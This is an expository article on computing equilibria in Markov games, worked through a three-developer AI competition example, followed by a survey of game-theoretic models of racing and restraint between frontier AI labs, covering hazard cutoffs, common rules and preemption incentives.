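|---|---|---|---|
| F in T | paces | 85.49 | 83.78 |
| F in L | paces | 94.77 | 93.12 |
| H in T | opens | 33.52 | 32.11 |
| H in L | opens | 28.89 | 28.30 |
| O in T | builds | 13.87 | 13.37 |
| O in L | builds | 10.78 | 10.28 |

This is also an MPE. Each developer has four deterministic Markov policies, so there are 64 combinations, and none of the other 62 is an equilibrium. O never builds in T, because it would lose 0.5 and gain nothing. H never opens in T, because it would lose 1 and make a worse state more likely. F's best response is to race, whatever H and O do in L. That leaves only H's and O's choices in L. If H opens while O rests, O would rather build, and if H is closed while O builds, O would rather rest, so neither combination is an equilibrium.

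### What F's records leave out

Suppose F has watched the industry for years, during which H has never opened, and has fitted a Markov decision process (MDP) to its records. The records contain the correct odds for Equilibrium 2, so the MDP estimates that L is worth 94.77 to F. If H and O then start responding as in Equilibrium 1, L is worth only 79.27. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would also contain no period in which H opened.

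The mistake doesn't change F's decision to race, because racing is its best response in both equilibria, but it could change other decisions. Moving from T to L is worth 9.27 in the fitted MDP but only 6 in Equilibrium 1. If F relied on the fitted MDP and could jump from T to L for 8, perhaps by buying a smaller competitor, it would do so and lose 2.

### H and O need each other

H and O both do better in Equilibrium 1 than in Equilibrium 2, in both states, but neither can move the game from Equilibrium 2 to Equilibrium 1 by changing only its own strategy. If H opened whenever F leads while O kept resting, H's value in L would fall from 28.89 to 25.08. O would gain nothing by building while H kept its current strategy, because there would be no weights to build on.

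If F always races, H gains from opening in L only if it expects O to build in more than 48 percent of such periods, and O gains from building only if it expects H to open in more than 67 percent of them. At these frequencies both are indifferent, so there is a further equilibrium in which both randomise. The thresholds aren't especially demanding, and H could make coordination easier by announcing that it will release weights whenever F leads. If O believes the announcement and builds, H has an incentive to follow through.

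However, Equilibrium 1 is worse for the three developers as a group. In T, moving from Equilibrium 2 to Equilibrium 1 means H and O together gain 4.58, while F loses 12.22. Cooperation between H and O mostly takes income away from F, and carrying it out has a cost. It also leaves the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent a period, because F races in both equilibria.

### Who would pay F to pace?

Suppose F must pace in every period while H and O play as in Equilibrium 1. There is no catastrophe, and the next state is L with probability 0.1 from either state. F's value in T is then (6 + 0.09 × 6) / 0.1 = 65.4, H's is 56.4, and O's is 27.75. H and O still have no reason to change their policies.

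| Value in T | F | H | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium 1 | 73.27 | 35.90 | 16.08 | 125.25 |
| F paces, others unchanged | 65.40 | 56.40 | 27.75 | 149.55 |

If F paces, the total rises by 24.30, but F loses 7.87, so it won't pace unpaid. A payment of a little over 0.79 per period, for as long as F paces, would be enough. H gains 20.50 and could easily afford this alone, but H and O would each rather the other paid. The arrangement also requires someone to be able to tell whether F is pacing, which this game assumes is possible.

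### Working backwards from the last period

The example was easy because we only had to check proposed equilibria. Finding equilibria is harder. If a game has a fixed last period, we can find them by backward induction. We solve the last period as a one-shot game, use its values to solve the period before, and continue back to the start.

In the last period of the three-developer game, there are no later payoffs to consider, so H closes, O rests and F is indifferent between racing and not racing. One period earlier, suppose the state is L and F races. If O builds, H can lower the chance of being in L in the last period from 0.9 to 0.5 by opening. Being in T instead of L in that period is worth 3 to H, so opening gains it 0.882 × 0.4 × 3, or 1.06, which exceeds the cost of 1. If H opens, building gains O 0.882 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.53, which exceeds the cost of 0.5. Opening and building are therefore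 best responses to each other, and closing and resting are too.

The same two possibilities come up in L in every earlier period, whichever we chose for the later ones, and backward induction does not determine which to choose. A twelve-period game has eleven periods with this choice, so it has at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 equilibria. If we always choose opening and building, the values approach those of Equilibrium 1 as the game gets longer, and if we always choose closing and resting, they approach those of Equilibrium 2.

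Games without a last period can be cut off, because discounting makes distant payoffs negligible. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) stops after ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ) periods, where ε is the error allowed when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, that is about 46 periods. The resulting policies are nonstationary, meaning that what a developer does in a state may depend on the date.

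### Shapley's iteration and what F can guarantee

When two players have directly opposed interests, the choice between equilibria doesn't matter, because all equilibria of a one-shot game of this kind have the same value. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents Shapley's method as backward induction repeated until the values stop changing.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example that can be solved by hand. The game alternates between two states whatever the players do, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first state they play matching pennies, which has a value of 0. In the second, the row player receives 0 or 3 from its first action and 2 or −1 from its second, depending on the column player's choice. If the row player chooses each action half the time, it averages 1 whatever the column player does, which is the value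 of that table. The values of the two states therefore satisfy V₁ = 0.9V₂ and V₂ = 1 + 0.9V₁, so V₁ ≈ 4.74 and V₂ ≈ 5.26. With more complicated transitions, we would guess the state values and update them repeatedly. Each round requires solving a linear program for every state and cuts the remaining error by at least a tenth, so 44 rounds reduce it by a factor of at least 100.

Garrido-Merchán also evaluates one pair of policies in this game, under which the row player gets 6.71 in the first state. This is more than the value of the game because the column player plays badly. A policy's good results against one opponent are evidence about the pair of policies, as F's results against a closed H were.

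Shapley's iteration is useful even in the three-developer game. If H and O were a single opponent that wanted only to hurt F, they would make L as unlikely as possible by closing in T and by opening and building in L. H and O do the same in Equilibrium 1. F's values there, 73.27 and 79.27, are therefore the most it can guarantee itself whatever H and O do, and no equilibrium can give it less. A modeller who can't find all the equilibria of a larger game can still compute this guaranteed minimum for each developer.

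### Iterating on equilibria when interests are mixed

An obvious way to extend Shapley's iteration is to replace the minimax value of each state's table with the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of that table. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) develops a learning method, Nash-Q, based on this idea. Each learner estimates Q-values for joint actions, where a Q-value is the payoff now plus the discounted value of what follows. After every period, it updates its estimates, assuming that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the current estimates.

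The table for L has more than one equilibrium, so all the learners need the same rule for choosing among them. Even with a shared rule, the update may no longer bring different guesses closer together. If the rule is "open and build whenever that is an equilibrium" and the learners start from the last-period values, F's next value in L is 12 + 0.882 × 9, or 19.94. If the guess for O's value in L is then raised from 1 to 1.15 and nothing else changes, building gains O only 0.49, which is less than its cost, so H closes and O rests. F's next value rises to 22.05, so a difference of 0.15 between two guesses has become a difference of 2.12.

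Proofs of convergence therefore need strong assumptions. Hu and Wellman's original 1998 proof claimed that the update always shrinks differences. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to that step and showed that it holds under stronger conditions. According to Garrido-Merchán, the guarantee for Nash-Q requires that, throughout learning, either every table has a global optimum (a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff) or every table has a saddle point (an equilibrium in which no player is hurt when another departs from it). The learners must also always select equilibria of that type. In practice, this limits the guarantee to games of pure cooperation or pure opposition.

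The three-developer game satisfies neither condition. It has no global optimum because, in L, F does best by racing against a closed H, but H does best only if F paces. It has no saddle point either, because O would hurt H by departing from "open and build", and H would hurt F by departing from "close and rest".

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The iteration on our example converges with either fixed rule. Hu and Wellman saw something similar in two small grid games whose tables violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values and sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Their learners also reached a jointly optimal path more often than ordinary single-agent Q-learners did, so the method can be useful without a guarantee of convergence.

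### When the values do not reveal the policy

Even correct Q-values may not be enough. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, using a game with two players, two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Only Player 1 chooses in state 1, and only Player 2 chooses in state 2. The player choosing can either keep, which leaves the state unchanged, or send, which moves the game to the other state.

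| | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so Player 2 prefers to keep as well, and then Player 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12.

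In that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to Player 1 in state 1. The Q-values therefore show that Player 1 is indifferent, but they do not determine how often it should send. The right frequency makes Player 2 indifferent, so it depends on Player 2's payoffs. If Player 2's payoffs when Player 1 keeps and when Player 2 sends both change from 0 to 0.25, Player 1 must send with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, but every Q-value in the game stays the same. A method that learns only the Q-values cannot distinguish the two games, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

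In the original game, value iteration starting from zero settles into a cycle of five pairs of policies. Player 1 sends while Player 2 keeps, then both send, then Player 1 keeps while Player 2 sends, and then both keep for two rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a pattern, played in reverse order, a cyclic equilibrium. The players choose their policies according to the time step, and neither can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. Player 1's value in state 1 varies between 5.2 and 6.8 over the cycle, compared with 4 in the stationary equilibrium.

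They also tested value iteration on randomly generated games. In 99.99 percent of turn-taking games, it found a stationary equilibrium or a cycle of at most 100 steps. When both players moved at once, with ten states and three actions each, there were 26 percent of games in which none of the update rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium, but one of the rules converged to a cycle about 99 percent of the time. Random payoffs don't represent an industry well, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model of AI developers would cycle.

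The three-developer game also has cyclic equilibria. For example, H and O could open and build in L only in odd-numbered periods. It is hard to see why real developers would do this, since the technology doesn't depend on whether a period is odd or even. If a solver returns a cycle, the modeller should ask what could cause it in practice, perhaps an annual budget or a regular release schedule, before treating it as a prediction.

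The impossibility result applies to methods that derive policies from Q-values alone. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) used a game of the same type to test methods that also adjust the policy directly, according to how much better each action would have done. Two of these methods found the stationary equilibrium.

### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that any algorithm can efficiently find a stationary equilibrium in every game. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

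The relevant class of problems is PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may take very long to find. In the standard example, End of the Line, each point in a network has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another end of a line. There must be one, because a line that starts somewhere in a finite network has to stop somewhere. But a short computer program can describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by calculating the neighbours of any point on request, and the line may run through most of them. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody has found an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

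*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that finding an approximate MPE is PPAD-complete. The problem must be at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, since a one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0. More surprisingly, adding states and an unlimited future doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

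In one-shot games, a modeller can avoid the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, in which players decide whether to follow a mediator before they hear its instructions. Linear programming finds one quickly. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that this approach fails for stationary policies in Markov games, where finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns, γ at 1/2 and an allowed error that stays fixed as the game grows. When players take turns, only one of them has a choice in any state, so a mediator has no simultaneous choices to coordinate and a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

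The proof turns a hard problem about circuits into a game. Each gate of the circuit becomes a few states. The probability that a player chooses one of its two actions represents the number on a wire, and the payoffs give the player an incentive to choose the probability that the gate requires. Anyone who could find a stationary equilibrium of this game could therefore solve the circuit problem.

Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is hard even without turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player alone controls the transitions while both affect the payoffs. A model in which only the frontier lab moves the state would have this form. A mediator has something to coordinate in these games, unlike in turn-taking ones, but the problem is still PPAD-complete with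 two players and two actions each. It becomes easy if the player who controls the transitions has no effect on payoffs.

The difficulty disappears if policies may depend on the date. Backward induction then needs only a linear program for each state and period, because the values of later periods are already known. A stationary policy is hard to compute because it has to be a best response given future values that the policy itself produces.

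These are worst-case results about how the effort grows. A particular small game may still be solvable, and checking a proposed equilibrium is easy even in a large game. In the earlier game with 500 states, we would solve 500 linear equations for each developer and then make 9,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. The joint optimum is also easy to compute, because it is the solution of an MDP over joint actions. So a modeller may be able to compute what three developers could achieve together but not what they would do separately.

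Researchers usually search for an equilibrium, check the result, and search again from a different starting point. One family of methods that Garrido-Merchán recommends starts with a few policies for each player, solves the game restricted to those policies, adds each player's best response to the solution, and repeats. Each best response is the solution of an MDP, so each step is manageable. But the equilibrium these methods find can depend on where they start. If we begin the three-developer game with a closed H and a resting O, F's best response is to race, and neither H nor O then gains by changing its policy. The search stops at Equilibrium 2 without finding Equilibrium 1. In a large game, a paper that reports one equilibrium has usually not shown that it is the only one.

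### What learning can guarantee

If equilibria are so hard to compute, we have little reason to assume that competing firms find them by trial and error. How much learning can achieve depends on the game and on how we define success.

Many guarantees use regret, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. If all players of a repeated one-shot game use methods whose average regret goes to zero, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues extended this to Markov games with an algorithm called SPoCMAR. It works backwards from the last period, running a low-regret method for every player in every state and passing the resulting values to the period before. It treats rarely visited states as if they gave the maximum reward, which encourages players to explore them. It also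 stores the policies that reached new states, and stops when it finds no more new states. The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose policies depend on the state and the period.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most

S³ × A / [(1 − γ)¹⁰ × ε³]

plays of the game, where S is the number of states and A the largest number of actions that any one player has. For the three-developer game with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, this comes to 5 × 10¹⁴. For the game with 500 states and 18 actions per developer, it is 2 × 10²². These are upper limits, and real learning may be much faster. But each play is an entire history of the industry from start to finish, and real developers get one. A guarantee of this kind is useful to somebody training policies in a simulator. It is not a reason to expect that companies will learn their way to an equilibrium.

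The players also need shared random numbers, which again amounts to having a mediator. Farina and colleagues point out that the problem with a single controller becomes easy if the players share a random number drawn once at the start. Low-regret learning then finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the number determines a complete stationary policy for every player. Finding one rule that depends only on the current state remains hard.

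Without a mediator, the positive results cover games with special structure. Donmez and colleagues' convergence result for games of pure opposition or identical interests holds even if players cannot see their rivals' actions. They also describe earlier results showing that players who gradually adjust their own policies reach an equilibrium in Markov potential games, a broader class than games of identical interests. In a potential game, roughly, a single function rises whenever one player improves its own position. Nobody has shown that competition among AI developers has such a function.

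Learners may reach a bad equilibrium even when their interests are identical. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two players each choose among three actions and receive the same payoff. If they match, they each get 10 for the first action, 6 for the second or 4 for the third. A mismatch between the first two actions gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While a player's partner is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33 and the third averages 1.33. Both players therefore learn to prefer the third action and get 4, although 10 was available. O is in a similar position. If H opens at random in half of the periods in which F leads, O should rest, because one half is below its threshold of 67 percent. An open-source community that has seen only occasional releases may sensibly decide not to invest in building on them, which gives H less reason to release.

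Learners may also never settle on fixed strategies. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) examines two well-known one-shot games in which standard models of adaptation never reach a Nash equilibrium. One of these models is fictitious play, where each player responds to its rivals' average past behaviour. In both games, play instead follows a stable cycle of six outcomes. Earlier work on one of the games found that players can earn much more on the cycle than in the equilibrium. In games like these, a forecast based on the equilibrium would be wrong about both the players' behaviour and their payoffs.

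## Racing and restraint between frontier labs

In some recent models, competing labs slow down without a government forcing them to if the danger is great enough, while in others no level of danger is enough. Much of this difference comes from what the models assume about how much of the risk a lab can remove by slowing down on its own.

### The first models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and taking fewer helps it finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

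*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with many rounds, in each of which a developer works safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. The thresholds below assume that the prize for finishing first is worth far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, and each keeps its half of the prize with probability 1 − p. Per round of work, safety is therefore better for both if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. But an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize. When developers imitate whoever does well, safe behaviour therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 at the same speed. If p is between 0.33 and 0.78,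 developers end up working unsafely although both would gain from safety. Adding developers that start safely and then copy their rival's last move does not change these thresholds.

Neither model allows developers to wait for safety research to catch up, or to act differently depending on whether they are ahead or behind. A Markov game allows both, because the state includes how far capability is ahead of safety and which developer is in the lead.

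### Two ways to play

Fudenberg and Koh use such a game to find out when two profit-maximising firms would restrain themselves. As before, the safety threshold rises at speed g, and only capability above it is dangerous. They compare two profiles of Markov policies.

In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every state. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader plays its best response to the follower's racing. When the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and develop at speed g once they reach it, which keeps them on it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.

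Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. The calculation is simplest if the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, however far above. Income that starts at 1, grows at rate x and loses value at rate y is worth 1/(y − x) in total. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and firms discount at rate r, so for firms that start on the threshold with a profit of 1:

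- if both race forever, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ);
- if both pace forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), since there is no risk;
- if a leader paces while a distant rival races, the leader gets 1/(r + β − gα), again without risk.

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. Below this cutoff, joint pacing cannot last indefinitely. A firm that races from a tie is always at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and its rival can at worst keep up with it. Racing therefore guarantees the firm at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, and below the cutoff that value is higher than the value of joint pacing.

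The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from comparing joint racing with pacing alone. If λ is at or below this value, a leader whose rival always races does better to keep racing. Above it, the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while, even if its lead is small and it has to resume racing before the rival catches up.

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Then pacing together is worth 0.400, pacing alone is worth 0.333, and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

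| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount at 30 percent a year, and profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race. The three hazards are then 3, 7.5 and 12 percent a year. At 3 percent, the firms race even though ten years of racing carries a 26 percent chance of disaster.

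### Why both outcomes can be stable

Racing is worthwhile if it raises a firm's profit growth by more than the hazard, and the cutoffs are where the two are equal. A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. Its profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival speeds up as well, and by the larger amount (1 − g)α if the rival's speed stays the same.

Under the pacing profile, a firm that races from a tie leaves its rival behind, and the rival then races too, so the extra speed brings only the smaller gain. Under the racing profile, the rival races anyway, so a firm that slows down gives up the larger gain. Between the cutoffs, the hazard is high enough to outweigh the smaller gain but not the larger one, so under either profile each firm's behaviour is sensible given what it expects from the other.

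Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above safety. To apply the cutoffs, they convert it to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. With α, β, r and g as above, they choose a slope that gives an effective hazard of 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. For a firm on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, racing is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. Whether the firm should instead pace until its rival catches up depends on what it expects both firms to do after that. If it expects both to race, slowing down is worth 0.340, so it should keep racing. If it expects both to pace, slowing down is worth 0.370, so it should slow down.

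Firms can sustain the pacing equilibrium without making promises or remembering past defections. A firm that speeds up becomes more capable than the other, and the other reacts to that gap. Because the gap is part of the current state, Markov policies can respond to the defection, which answers much of the objection that they cannot punish anyone.

However, the theorem does not imply that firms will pace from every starting point. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the same parameters, two equally capable firms above the threshold pause only if safety will catch up within 0.085 units of time, or about ten months if a unit is ten years. With a hazard of 1.2, they wait for up to 22 months. If safety is further behind, both do better by racing forever than by waiting, because they give up growth while they wait and the danger continues. In this example, even a hazard well above the upper cutoff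 would not produce restraint if safety research were already several years behind the most capable systems.

### Faster safety research and greater patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay on the threshold can develop faster and so gain less by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 then allows pacing, and at 0.75 racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, provided each further unit of distance adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

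Patience has no effect on the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, a race becomes more dangerous over time, and patient firms give more weight to the later danger. Suppose g is close to 1 and the hazard is κ times the distance above safety. The cutoffs for κ are approximately (α − β)(r − α + β) and α(r − α + β), or 2 and 4 in the example. If the firms are more patient, so that r is 2 instead of 3, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2. When κ is 3, racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria among the less patient firms, but only pacing is among the more patient ones. Since the cutoffs stay above zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

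### What memory adds

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, memory does not make permanent pacing easier to sustain, although it can sustain cooperation in some other games. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, a grim trigger that punishes any departure from pacing with permanent racing supports permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The same condition applies to the Markov policies. The grim trigger result also covers profit functions that are not exponential. Pacing must then be worth at least as much as joint racing for each firm at every capability level they will pass through, so an understanding to pace could fail today because both firms expect pacing to become worse than joint racing later.

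Below the lower cutoff, strategies that depend on past play cannot sustain permanent pacing either, because the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing does not depend on its rival's strategy. Other outcomes, such as temporary slowdowns, are harder to rule out. Fudenberg and Koh show that every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race if r + λ also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that bound is 5 and r + λ is only 3.3 at a hazard of 0.3, so the theorem does not settle that case, though it would if r were 5.

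They also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date, for r above α and g above one half. The limit holds because a firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. If disaster were too likely in an equilibrium, expected profits would be too low to give both firms that minimum.

Cooperation between the firms need not make anybody safer. For some parameters between the cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop at risk than by pacing, but taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. Taking turns can be more profitable only if r + λ is less than α, which means that a firm's profit grows faster during its own turn than discounting and danger reduce it. This is impossible in the running example, where r alone exceeds α, but possible with r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6.

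### How much slower a common rule would be

Fudenberg and Koh's theorems show when restraint is possible, but not how much it would matter. Gan calculates the effect of restraint for three labs over a takeoff, the period in which capability rises from 0 to 1 on the scale described earlier. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. A lab a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as the rival to win.

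Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. It cannot speed up when a rival pulls ahead or slow down when the danger grows. The model therefore resembles a one-shot game whose payoffs come from a dynamic model. It is not a full Markov game, even though capability, compute and safety knowledge change over time.

A lab that arrives a month later loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, 0.25 from waiting and 2.5 from being less likely to win. The delay also lowers the risk, but slowing one lab out of three removes only a third of the hazard that slowing all three would. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for all labs, one of them wins the prize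 in any case, so only the loss from waiting counts. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

Gan also considers removing each of the two causes of racing while keeping the other. In one case, arriving early does not help a lab win. In the other, each lab takes into account all the hazard that its own research adds.

| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
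|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts its full hazard | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's equation for the growth of capability.)

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which of two causes is removed first, the contest or the labs' undercounting of their hazard. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction to 5.8 percent under the common rule. If each lab already counts its full hazard, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33 to 5.8 percent, which is 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts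 only a third of its hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to make up for any loss, including a lower chance of winning.

These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement about the scenario's length, the number of labs and the 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan chose the importance of arriving early so that labs in the model would spend half of their compute on research, so that share is not a prediction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads the labs to choose the 50 percent share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. These estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they do not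 assume a full-speed takeoff, but they show how much the results depend on the assumed risk.

The common rule is extreme because it would require labs to hold their research share at 0.06 percent, less than one eight-hundredth of what the racing labs use, for almost six years. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

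### More labs, and one careful lab

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each spends 11 percent of its compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each spends 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 percent. Each lab then has more rivals from whom to win the prize and takes a smaller part of the hazard into account. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. A much simpler model by Armstrong and colleagues also suggests that more labs increase the risk.

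One lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule holding all three labs to 0.06 percent. The rivals' response depends on the prize, and with a smaller prize they would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

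The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's game is in a stronger position, because it alone controls the hazard until somebody catches up.

### When the size of the catastrophe does not matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do all human cognitive tasks), and the game ends when one of them does. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise both players lose C. If it is safe, the player that did not deploy gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

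deploying first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)C − I

following: SpV − (1 − p)C.

The expected loss (1 − p)C appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)p], and this threshold doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and let I be 10, p be 0.8 and C be 100. A player prefers to deploy first when V exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. At a V of 30, the player that deploys first expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both want to be first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If C rises to 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

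Racing gets worse if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. A player that puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 expects to reduce the risk by going first. With C at 100, that difference of 0.1 is worth 10, which cancels the loss from deploying, so the player deploys at any positive V. A worse catastrophe, meaning a larger C, then increases the incentive to deploy.

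The cancellation depends on what would happen if a player waited. Tan assumes that the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of success, so waiting does not make anybody safer. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. With S at 0, deploying first is better only if

pV − I > (1 − q)(1 − p)C.

Once again, the size of the catastrophe, C, affects whether a player should deploy. The larger C is, the more confident the player must be that its rival will deploy. If V is 30 and C is 100, a player should deploy if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that its rival will. If C is 1,000, the threshold rises to 93 percent.

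Tan acknowledges a related model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the different result to the stage of the race, because his game assumes that the race is already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is open to dispute for real developers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible, and they argue that a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If it could not, S would not be zero.

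The three recent models differ in how much risk a lab removes by slowing down alone. In Tan's game, it removes none. In Gan's game with three labs, it removes a third of what a joint slowdown would. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader removes all of the risk for as long as it stays ahead. A follower in that game resembles Tan's players. Its speed does not affect the hazard until it catches up, so it races however high the hazard is. The models are compatible because they describe labs in different positions. Tan's result fits best when two labs are about to finish equally risky systems and neither sees any sign that the other will wait.

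### The calls to pace development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In an open letter, more than 1,300 people asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

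Such statements are easy to make, but they could still matter a good deal between the two cutoffs, where racing and pacing are both equilibria and a firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Below the lower cutoff, each firm would break its word because it would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, racing by everyone is unstable even without any statements. Nobody has estimated the hazard, the speed of safety progress or the profit coefficients well enough to determine which case applies. The executives' agreement is not good evidence either, because a firm that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

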